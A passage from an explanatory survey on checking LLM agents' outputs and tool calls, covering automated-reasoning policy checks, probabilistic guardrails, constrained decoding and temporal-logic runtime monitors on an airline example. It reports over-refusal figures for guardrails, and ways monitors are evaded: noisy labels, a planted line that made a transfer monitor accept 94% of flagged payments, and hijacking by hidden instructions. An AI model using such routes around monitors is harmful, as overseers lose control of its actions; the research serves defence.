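where a false acceptance is a VALID verdict on an answer that doesn't deserve one. They started from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents with answers by human annotators. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that should not pass, mostly by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. The service checked each of them three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed:

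| | VALID | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131 decisions) | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers (558 decisions) | 10 | 548 |

The service made ten false acceptances in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A program that never returned VALID would have a soundness of 100%. The service recognized only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

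An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report that 14.9% of correct answers were marked VALID. They defend the soundness measure by arguing that companies running chatbots in regulated industries want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval. An answer that isn't marked VALID can still be revised or sent to a member of staff. Avoiding wrong approvals is a sensible priority for mortgage advice, but it meant that the other 85% of correct answers in this test needed another step.

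In this test, 169 of the 179 answers marked VALID were correct, or 94.4%. That share depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are correct before the check. If nine out of ten were correct and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of the accepted answers would be correct. If only half were, the share would be 89%.

The evaluation also tested redundant translation. With a single translation, the service made 27 false acceptances and recognized 28% of the correct answers. Requiring three models to agree on the translation cut the false acceptances to 10 but roughly halved the number of correct answers that passed. Those 10 passed despite unanimous translations, so either the models made the same translation error or the extracted rules were wrong.

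Three language-model judges that read the policy directly, and that also had to agree, made 30 false acceptances and accepted 32.4% of the correct answers. That is about as good as the solver with one translation. The full system has a real but modest advantage over the judges, with 20 fewer false acceptances in 558 chances, but it accepts fewer than half as many correct answers. It also takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

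An and colleagues point out that the test's mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that models actually make. The results may also understate what a careful company could achieve, because nobody had reviewed the rules. For the airline's refund policy, several hours of human revision removed both false acceptances in a set of 62 test decisions and raised the share of correct answers recognized from 25% to 45.5%. However, the revisers had used some of those tests while they worked, and only about a third were new to them.

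It is unclear whether the advertised 99% comes from this evaluation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later limited the figure to "unambiguous translations", a condition missing from the launch notice. The paper's soundness measure doesn't have that condition either, because it includes ambiguous cases in its count of all decisions.

### Fixing the rules and training the translators

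A company can write test questions and specify the verdict it expects for each. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* attributes a failed test to either the translation or the rules. If the translation has `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24 for an employee with two years of service, the company should rewrite the variable's description. If the translation is right but the verdict is wrong, the company should change a rule.

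Since June 2026, the service has been able to propose both kinds of repair (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One tool identifies the changes a policy needs to pass its tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions to make ambiguous translations less frequent. The user approves each change before it takes effect.

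That approval matters because both tools can meet their goals without making the policy correct. A policy can pass every test and still be wrong about a case that no test covers. If a test's expected verdict is mistaken, the tool will look for rules that reproduce the mistake. A more precise description can also make all the models agree on the wrong meaning, which would remove the ambiguity warnings that were the only sign something was unclear.

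Another approach is to train a model to do the translation. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) wanted a small model to translate faster and more cheaply than a large one. They had a large model translate each training example ten times and used a solver to group the translations by meaning. If one group was clearly dominant, they treated a translation from it as correct. If its lead was less clear, a language model chose between the two largest groups. If no group stood out, they merged the top two versions or dropped the example. They then trained the small model on the results.

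Training raised the share of first translations that were logically equivalent to the reference from 15.6% to 44.1% on FOLIO, a set of general logic problems. With ten attempts, the small trained model produced at least one equivalent translation for 55.2% of the problems. It was also about four times as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7, the kind of large model used as the teacher. But more than half of its first translations were wrong, and the test used textbook-style problems rather than customers' messages.

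In a separate comparison, Hou and colleagues found that picking from the largest group gave a correct translation for 25.9% of problems, while the two largest groups together contained one for 30.6%. So the second-largest group sometimes had a correct translation when the largest was wrong. Training on the largest group's version also risks teaching the small model any misreading the large model makes consistently.

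### Probabilities instead of true and false

In all these systems, the translation step must settle the value of each variable or leave it empty before the solver starts. If an employee writes "I work most days", for example, the translation must record the employee as full-time or not, or leave that variable empty. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the uncertainty on to the rules. Its system checks chatbot conversations against general safety rules, such as refusing to help with crimes but not refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

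For each predicate, PL-Guard prompts a language model to judge whether it is true of the conversation and takes the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word. PL-Guard passes these to ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Suppose someone asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. The model gives a probability of 0.867 that the chatbot refused and 0.621 that the request was harmless. The rule for an unjustified refusal requires both, so ProbLog multiplies them and gets about 0.54. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard prompts the chatbot to answer the question.

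Multiplying the probabilities treats the two facts as independent, and it makes rules with many conditions hard to trigger. Two conditions with a probability of 0.7 each yield only 0.49. Chatterji and colleagues also did not calibrate the probabilities, so predicates rated 0.7 may not be true 70% of the time.

They tested PL-Guard on 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe, with Phi-3, a small and now dated model. A newer model graded the final answers:

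| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Refusals or needless limits on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard was much stricter than the judge and refused far more harmless requests. Chatterji and colleagues did not test a version with plain true-or-false predicates, so the results can't show how much the probabilities contributed. The clearest benefit of the probabilities may be in tracing errors. In one case, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the chatbot gave procedural advice. The model had given the request only a 0.060 probability of being harmful and the answer 0.107, so ProbLog calculated a risk of 0.006 and left the answer unchanged. The arithmetic was correct, but none of the predicates covered whose record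 it was or whether the user had permission to see it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates that do.

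## What can be enforced while the model is still writing?

Constrained decoding enforces rules while the model is writing, by blocking any next token that could not lead to a permitted text. A checker that tests finished text can only reject it or return it to the model for revision.

### Masking one token at a time

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program reads the text so far before each pick and produces a token mask, a list that marks every token as permitted or forbidden. The software then sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks from them.

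Suppose the airline's agent is writing a payment call and has got as far as `{"amount": `. The field may hold only 250, 400 or 600. With an imaginary vocabulary of seven tokens, the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `€` | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| `6` | 0.30 | yes | 0.60 |
| `4` | 0.15 | yes | 0.30 |
| `2` | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 |
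| `50` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| `00` | 0.03 | no | 0 |
| `}` | 0.02 | no | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.5, so masking doubles the probability of each. If the software picks `6`, the next mask permits only `00`, because 650 is not on the list. After 600, the mask permits only the closing bracket. The call is therefore always well formed.

The output can still be wrong. The correct amount for the flight from Lisbon to Vienna is €400, but this model would write 600 in 60% of cases. The mask doubled the probability of both the correct first digit, 4, and the incorrect 6.

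The mask also forces the model to fill in the field. If no compensation is due and the model would have written "none", the airline's pattern makes it write a payment instead. The pattern therefore needs an alternative, such as a second permitted call that refers the claim to a member of staff. Guidance's *llg go brrr*, which describes a masking engine called llguidance, gives a similar example in which the model may write either an address in a fixed format or a sentence declining to help.

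### How an engine computes the mask

A finite automaton can recognize the three amounts, 250, 400 and 600. It has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each character. The first character must be a 2, a 4 or a 6. A 4 or a 6 must be followed by two zeros, and a 2 must be followed by a 5 and a zero. A token is permitted if the automaton can read all its characters from the current state.

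Real vocabularies contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, so testing them one by one would be slow. llguidance arranges them in a tree by their opening characters. When the automaton rejects a 3, llguidance skips `3`, `35`, `350` and every other token that starts with 3.

Most tool calls are written in JSON, and developers usually describe the permitted calls in JSON Schema, a standard for listing the fields, their types and their allowed values. A finite automaton can handle a flat list of fields, but JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, and the automaton's fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton tracks them with a stack, adding a marker for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket.

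The stack makes the mask slower to compute, because the validity of a token such as `}}` can depend on what lies further down. For the vast majority of tokens, only the top of the stack matters, so the engine in *XGrammar* (2024) precomputes their validity and runs the full automaton only for the rest. llguidance uses a fast pattern matcher for words and numbers, and runs its slower parser for nested structure on only 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

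Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. An ordinary processor can compute the mask while the graphics processor runs the model, so there is no delay if the mask is ready first. The available time is 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token by Guidance's estimate, and llguidance needs about 0.05 on average. Constraints can even save time, because when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, the Guidance library inserts it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 to 17 milliseconds per token for a small model without constraints, 6 to 9 with Guidance, and 30 to 47 with another engine, Outlines, which also needed several seconds to prepare each schema.

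### Schemas that engines don't fully enforce

Geng and colleagues also tested whether engines enforce the schemas that developers actually write. They collected 9,558 of them, from function signatures to configuration files. The table gives the share of schemas for which each engine produced valid output, for the collection closest to tool calls and for a much harder one:

| Engine | Function signatures | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields |
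|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 90% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% |

OpenAI and Gemini ran their own models, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others. They scored low mostly because they rejected schemas with features they did not support. When OpenAI's service accepted a schema, its output complied with it at least 92% of the time in every collection.

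When an engine rejects a schema, the developer at least finds out. It is worse if the engine accepts the schema and then fails to enforce part of it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar failed to process schemas in only 3 groups but let through invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 groups and let through invalid output in 1. With an engine like XGrammar, the airline's schema might limit payments to three listed amounts, and the agent could still pay €900. Running an ordinary schema validator on the finished call would catch that.

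These results date from January 2025, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which developed Guidance. Engines have changed since then. For example, OpenAI had switched to llguidance by May 2025. A company that uses a model through a provider's API still depends on what that provider supports, and some support only JSON.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

One might expect masking to give the same results as letting the model write freely and throwing away every text that breaks the rule. It doesn't, as Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Let P(w) be the model's probability of writing the complete text w. Throwing away the forbidden texts gives each permitted text the probability

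Q(w) = P(w) ÷ (the sum of P over all permitted texts)

To sample from Q one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token t that could follow the text so far, s:

```
exact:    Q(t | s)  is proportional to  P(t | s) × c(s + t)
masking:  M(t | s)  is proportional to  P(t | s) × 1  if c(s + t) > 0

P(t | s) × 0  otherwise
```

Here c(s + t) is the probability that the model would produce a permitted text if it continued without constraints after t. Masking does not distinguish between a token that almost never leads to a permitted text and one that always does.

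Park and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that permits 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the numbers for a model that assigns every string the same probability, so each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time, after which the mask allows only zeros. So 00000 gets a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 strings get 1/32 each. The missing weights are c = 1/16 after a 0, since only one of the 16 possible endings is permitted, and c = 1 after a 1. Including these weights gives each permitted string a probability of 1/17 again.

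The effect is large in a real model too. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1. It produced one about 90% of the time when it wrote freely, but only 30% of the time under the mask, which often forced it to write 00000.

The same could happen to the airline. Suppose a field for the cause of a cancellation may hold only `weather_closure` or `crew_hours`, and the model is inclined to write "weather was fine, crew out of hours". It gives `weather` a probability of 0.6 as the first token and `crew` a probability of 0.4. It would follow `weather` with `_closure` only 1% of the time, but `crew` with `_hours` 90% of the time. Discarding invalid texts would leave `weather_closure` with a probability of 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.36), or about 1.6%. Masking raises it to 60%. The record would then give weather as the cause, and the airline might refuse a claim it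 should pay.

Discarding and retrying gives exact results, but it is very slow when the model rarely writes a permitted text. Park and colleagues proposed a compromise, ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and lowers its estimates of c whenever a sample runs into a dead end. It gets closer to Q with every sample, though sometimes very slowly. On one programming problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, against 12 with plain masking. On another, it produced 69 correct samples, against 363 with plain masking.

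Another option is to train the model to write text that fits the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this, and it improved results under masking by 9.8 points on average without slowing the model down.

A more ordinary distortion occurs when tokens don't line up with the grammar. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would write "89,000" but the format allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model, forced off the sequence it would normally write, might produce 890000 instead of 89000.

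### Does a fixed format make reasoning worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that several models solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and researchers have argued about the effect since. Stricter formats generally lowered performance more. On classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a list, the strict format often helped.

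Part of the loss came from the order of the output fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave its answer before any reasoning. With a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and a schema that the service strictly enforced, accuracy on school mathematics was lower than in free text (91.7% compared with 94.6%), but accuracy on the letter task was higher (86.1% compared with 83.1%).

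In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. The prompt for JSON mode in the letter task told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. When Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher on all of them. Kurt works for .txt, which sells structured generation, but the flaw in the prompt is obvious. Geng and colleagues later reused Kurt's prompts with a newer Llama model and found that masking left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to about 4 points.

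*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, which none of the work above did. It tested six models with downloadable weights on three reasoning tests and four formats. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6, so the request caused most of the loss. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of that loss. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

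Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But when a mask enforced XML, another data format, the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points on competition mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to XML.

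Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that, under certain conditions, masking an answer cannot make the right answer less likely. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning that precedes the answer must be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must permit the right answer. Then

masked probability of the right answer = original probability ÷ Z

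where Z multiplies together, for each step on the way to the right answer, the total probability of the tokens the mask permits. None of these factors can exceed 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it alone. In the payment example, the first factor was 0.5, which is why the probability of the `4` rose from 0.15 to 0.30. Their experiments on eleven open models fit the proof. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that excluded impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters in the letter task.

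This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. In the cancellation example, the mask raises the probability of `crew_hours` from 0.36 to 0.40, as the proof requires, but it also raises `weather_closure` from 0.006 to 0.60. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, though for an agent this is less serious than a wrong answer in the right format. If the agent writes "weather was fine, crew out of hours" in that field, the software rejects the call and the model can try again, but if it writes `weather_closure`, the software accepts the wrong answer.

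For the airline, the evidence favours letting the model reason in free text first and applying the mask only when it writes the tool call. If the schema has a field for reasons, that field should come before the amount.

### Which rules about meaning fit in a mask?

A mask can enforce more than spelling. The airline could make the agent state the distance band before the amount, with a pattern that permits only three combinations:

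```
{"band": "up to 1500 km",  "amount": 250}
{"band": "middle band",    "amount": 400}
{"band": "long distance",  "amount": 600}
```

Once the model has written the band, it can write only one amount, so the two always agree. They can still both be wrong if the model picks the wrong band. The order also matters, because if the amount came first, a mistaken 600 would force the model to write "long distance" after it.

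Programming languages have much richer rules of this sort. Many give every value a type, such as number or text, and reject programs that use one type where another is required. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a mask that enforces such rules for a large part of TypeScript. In their tests of open models, 94% of the compilation errors in generated programs were failed type checks, and only 6% were syntax errors. A mask that enforces only the grammar would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

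In one of the paper's examples, CodeLlama has stored a number under the name `num` and then writes `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. Without the engine, CodeLlama would have continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but passes a number. The engine records the type of every name the program has declared, so it can identify `num` as a number and block that continuation. It then searches for operations that could turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and permits it. CodeLlama adds `.toString()` and completes the program correctly.

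While the model is writing, the engine has to decide whether some continuation would make the partial program valid. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks finished programs and would reject almost any half-written line. Pushdown automata handle context-free grammars, which can't express type rules in general, so Mündler and colleagues designed a new kind of automaton that also tracks types.

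When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the mask cut compilation errors by more than half, but the share of programs that worked as intended rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. A program can satisfy every type rule and still compute the wrong result, just as a payment call can specify an amount that is permitted but not owed.

Type rules suit a mask because the engine needs only the text already written and the fixed definition of the language. The airline's rules depend on facts that the text of a tool call doesn't contain, such as how far the flight was, when the passenger learned of the cancellation and whether the airline has already paid. A developer could look up the distance first and build a mask for that one booking that permits only 400. But ordinary code would then have already determined the amount, so it could fill in the field directly without a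 mask.

Records can also change after the model has written the call. If two agents handle the same claim, both may write a valid payment call before either one runs. Only a check on the finished call, made just before it runs, can detect that the first payment has gone out.

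## How can a checker apply rules that depend on what happened earlier?

Suppose the airline's agent can also send marketing emails, and the airline forbids sending them without the recipient's prior consent. As with the rule against paying twice, the proposed call looks the same whether or not the rule allows it, so the checker needs the trace.

A monitor is a checker that follows a trace as it grows. Rereading the whole trace before every call would take longer and longer, so the monitor keeps a summary, called its state, and updates it after each event. For the consent rule, the state is a list of the people who have consented. For the rule against paying twice, it is a list of the passengers and flights that the airline has already paid for.

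### Reading a formula about the past

Temporal logic lets the author of a policy state a rule about the past and leaves the lists to a general-purpose monitor. It adds a few words about time to ordinary logic, and the most useful one here is ONCE, which means "at some point up to now". Authors usually write the formula so that it describes a violation:

```
marketing_email(p) AND NOT ONCE consent(p)
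```

In plain English, this means "a marketing email is about to go to person p, and p has never consented". If that is true of anyone, the monitor blocks the call. The letter p stands for the same person in both places, so one passenger's consent can't cover another's.

The formula has a hole, though. A passenger who consents in March and withdraws in April has still consented once. The operator SINCE closes it:

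```
marketing_email(p) AND NOT ((NOT withdrawal(p)) SINCE consent(p))
```

Now the email is a violation unless p consented at some point and has not withdrawn since.

Some versions of the logic also measure time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))`, which forbids exporting an item unless someone consented to it within the past 24 hours. In the paper's invented log, consent arrives at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports the item at hours 12, 48 and 60. The monitor flags only the export at hour 48, because the latest consent is then 48 hours old.

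A rule that seems to be about the future can often be rewritten as a check on the current step and earlier ones. For example, "After a customer asks for erasure, never mention that customer again" is broken at any step where `mentions(p) AND ONCE erasure(p)` is true, so the monitor can test that condition at each step.

### What stopping can and cannot achieve

Not every rule can be restated this way. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analyzed monitors that watch a program step by step and can only stop it before a step that would break the rule. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules of the form "nothing bad happens".

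The monitor can check only the steps taken so far. If a trace breaks the rule now but a later step might repair it, the monitor still can't let the program continue, because the program might end before the repair. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. The consent rule meets this condition, because an email sent without prior consent stays a violation even if the passenger consents the next day.

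A monitor can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen, which computer scientists call a liveness property. No unfinished trace breaks the rule "every passenger who is owed compensation eventually gets it", because the payment could always be the next step. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. An airline's agent that stops acting would get past the monitor in the same way.

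A monitor can't enforce a deadline such as "pay within seven days", even though it is a safety property. Once the eighth day begins without payment, the violation can't be undone, but it happens because time passes, and no monitor can block that. Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The paper shows that a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". The airline's monitor could warn a member of staff on the sixth day, but that only helps if the person acts.

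According to Schneider, a checker that lets the agent try something else after a refusal can enforce no more rules than one that stops the agent altogether. A checker can enforce more rules if it can change the sequence of actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They proved that these monitors can enforce every safety property, except a degenerate one that forbids everything, and some liveness properties. They also required monitors to be transparent, meaning that a monitor must not change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule.

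For example, if the airline wants an entry in its accounts for every payment, the monitor could hold back a payment until the agent proposes the matching entry and then release both. It could also write the entry itself. But an agent often needs the result of one call, such as a payment reference, before it can write the next, so holding back the payment may leave the agent stuck. The monitor also can't insert a passenger's consent, because only the passenger can give it.

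### Four data-protection rules on live agents

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, applied these ideas to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Their monitor, C-Trace, sits between the agent and its tools and records messages, tool calls, results, consents and erasure requests as events. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and with its purposes, such as support or marketing. The company's policy assigns a purpose to each tool. C-Trace then tests four predicates:

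| Principle | What must hold | A call or message it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Processing data for a purpose needs an earlier consent for that purpose | a marketing email to someone who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | The policy must declare every purpose | an export to an analytics system the policy doesn't list |
| Data minimization | A tool call may carry only the data its purposes need | a refund lookup that includes a government ID number |
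| Erasure | Nothing may disclose a person's identifier after an erasure request | reading back an address the customer asked to delete |

The policy can exempt a purpose such as support from the consent rule by marking it as a "legitimate interest", another legal ground for using data. When a call breaks a rule, C-Trace either blocks it or removes the unnecessary data and checks the call again. C-Trace records blocked calls in an audit log but leaves them out of the history it uses for later checks.

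Only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. In the paper's running example, a customer tells the shop's agent that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks to be signed up. The model accepts this and proposes the email. C-Trace treats the claim as an ordinary user message, so it finds no consent event and blocks the call. It would also block an email to someone who had consented on a paper form that nobody entered into the system, but that mistake seems better than emailing someone who never consented.

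As printed, the consent formula has no term for withdrawal, so an opt-in would still count after the customer opted out. It also doesn't specify whose consent is needed, so it is safe only if each trace covers a single customer.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, set up to carry out requests without objecting so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as the monitor's successes. Each agent faced 400 hostile dialogues, 100 for each principle, and 100 harmless ones. Half of the hostile dialogues were requests for the forbidden act in various styles, and the other half opened with text from published collections of adversarial prompts.

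Without a monitor, the shop's agent broke the consent rule in all 100 dialogues that targeted the rule. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks each message separately for personal data, prevented only 2 of these violations. It did much better against excessive data, which is visible in the call, and cut the success rate of these attacks on the shop from 90% to 15%. C-Trace cut the success rate of every kind of attack on every agent to 0% and blocked none of the harmless dialogues. It took about two millionths of a second per event.

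The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because C-Trace had perfect labels in this test and the program that decided whether an attack had succeeded read the same trace and the same policy. Kahani and colleagues say that this checks the logic and guarantees nothing about real use. They also gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge a sample of the violations. It agreed in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent, which the paper attributes to real uncertainty about when a message sent through a support channel requires consent.

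### When the history is wrong, missing or forged

Outside the laboratory, a program has to find the personal data in free text, and it will miss some. (How such fact classification fails in general is a larger subject.) Kahani and colleagues imitated this by deleting each label at random with a fixed probability. In a separate run, they added wrong labels to harmless dialogues. The table gives the worst result among the four agents, counting only attacks that succeeded without a monitor:

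| Noise | Consent | Purpose | Excess data | Erasure | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

The purpose rule never fails because it uses only the purpose labels, which the noise did not change. The consent rule fails because it applies only to events that carry personal data. If the label for the email address disappears, C-Trace treats the marketing email as containing no personal data and allows it. The airline could avoid this by requiring consent for every call to the marketing function, whatever data the extractor finds. The erasure rule cannot be fixed this way, since a name can appear in any message.

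Random deletion is also a mild test, because a real extractor may miss the same unfamiliar address format every time, and an attacker who discovered this could exploit it repeatedly.

Sometimes the history is missing because nobody recorded it. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal formulas, on recorded runs from two security benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against hijacking by instructions hidden in emails or documents. STAC contains 483 attacks made of steps that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

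The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary work, which would make the agent nearly useless for banking.

The problem was in the data, not the formulas. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so "no earlier approval" is always true and the rule flags every payment. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Neither benchmark records when each event happened, so neither can be used to test a rule such as the 24-hour limit on consent.

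Adding a field for approvals would not be enough. In an AgentDojo run, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. STAC has more turns, but an approval comes before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks. Kekatos and colleagues found more approvals in τ-bench, which simulates customer service and tells agents to get confirmation before they change a booking or an order. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5% contain an approval in the right place. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to test whether an approval rule would stop any. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future benchmarks should record for every event, including the time, an approval number, and the state of the system before and after.

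Where the recordings did contain useful history, the logic reduced false alarms. One refined rule flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. On the banking tasks, the general payment rule flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs, while the refined rule flagged 70% and 24%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the refinement removed 75 false alarms. It added none, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

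It also gave attackers a new way to get past the monitor. The monitor recognized known recipients by the format of the text, and a single planted line in that format made it accept 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule so that a recipient counts as known only if the name came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line stopped working, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The two versions give identical results on recordings without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. C-Trace's treatment of consent follows the same principle that anyone who can write to the history can decide what the monitor allows.

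### Checking the plan before the first step

A monitor that checks only past steps may refuse a step too late for the agent to complete the task properly. If the agent cancels a passenger's ticket and the monitor then correctly refuses to let it book the replacement, the passenger is left without a ticket. It would help if the monitor knew which steps could come next. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a classification in which a monitor's power depends partly on what it knows in advance about the paths a program can take. A monitor has no such knowledge of a language model's path unless the model commits to a plan.

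He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the model write its plan in a small formal language, as a diagram of steps with conditions on the branches. A plan to cancel a reservation might look up the booking, compute how long ago the customer made it, cancel if that was within 24 hours, and otherwise decline. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier examines every path through the diagram. It checks that each call will have valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path breaks a rule. The cancellation plan fails because the airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The model then gets a description of the fault and up to eight retries.

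The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan as it works but may depart from them, so a monitor also checks every call. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan gives the agent a permitted way to continue.

Planning also makes some duties to act checkable. One set of tasks requires the agent to read back every file it has written. A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce this, because the agent could always read the file later. Soteria verifies that every path to a successful end includes this read, and checks for unfinished duties when the agent declares the task complete. Schneider's limit still applies, since an agent that crashes right after writing a file won't read it back.

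He and colleagues compared Soteria with two rule-based monitors, a language-model judge and an unguarded agent on 207 tasks with four models. Agents using Soteria broke no rules, while no alternative avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 46.5%.

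The perfect record should be discounted somewhat because the monitor blocks exactly what the evaluation counts as a violation. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. When they switched off the monitor but kept the verified plans in a test with GPT-5.4-mini, only 80% of the airline tasks were free of violations, so the plans alone did not prevent all violations. The plans more likely help the agent complete more tasks, though no test paired the same monitor with an agent that had no plan.

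Of 43 long office and file tasks, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without any guardrail, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without one. Planning is expensive in conversations because the agent makes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Opus cost 80 cents instead of 32.

### Proving a policy for every possible trace

Soteria verifies one plan at a time. A company might prefer to prove once that its policy prevents a given outcome whatever the agent does. The solver that compares Cedar policies covers every possible request, but it considers each one separately, and an agent can do harm through a series of requests that are each acceptable on their own.

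*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that run commands on a computer by attaching a label to every file and passing the label along with the data. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the copy changed the report's label from "Public" to "Sensitive". The labels serve as the monitor's state, and they work however many intermediate files the agent uses.

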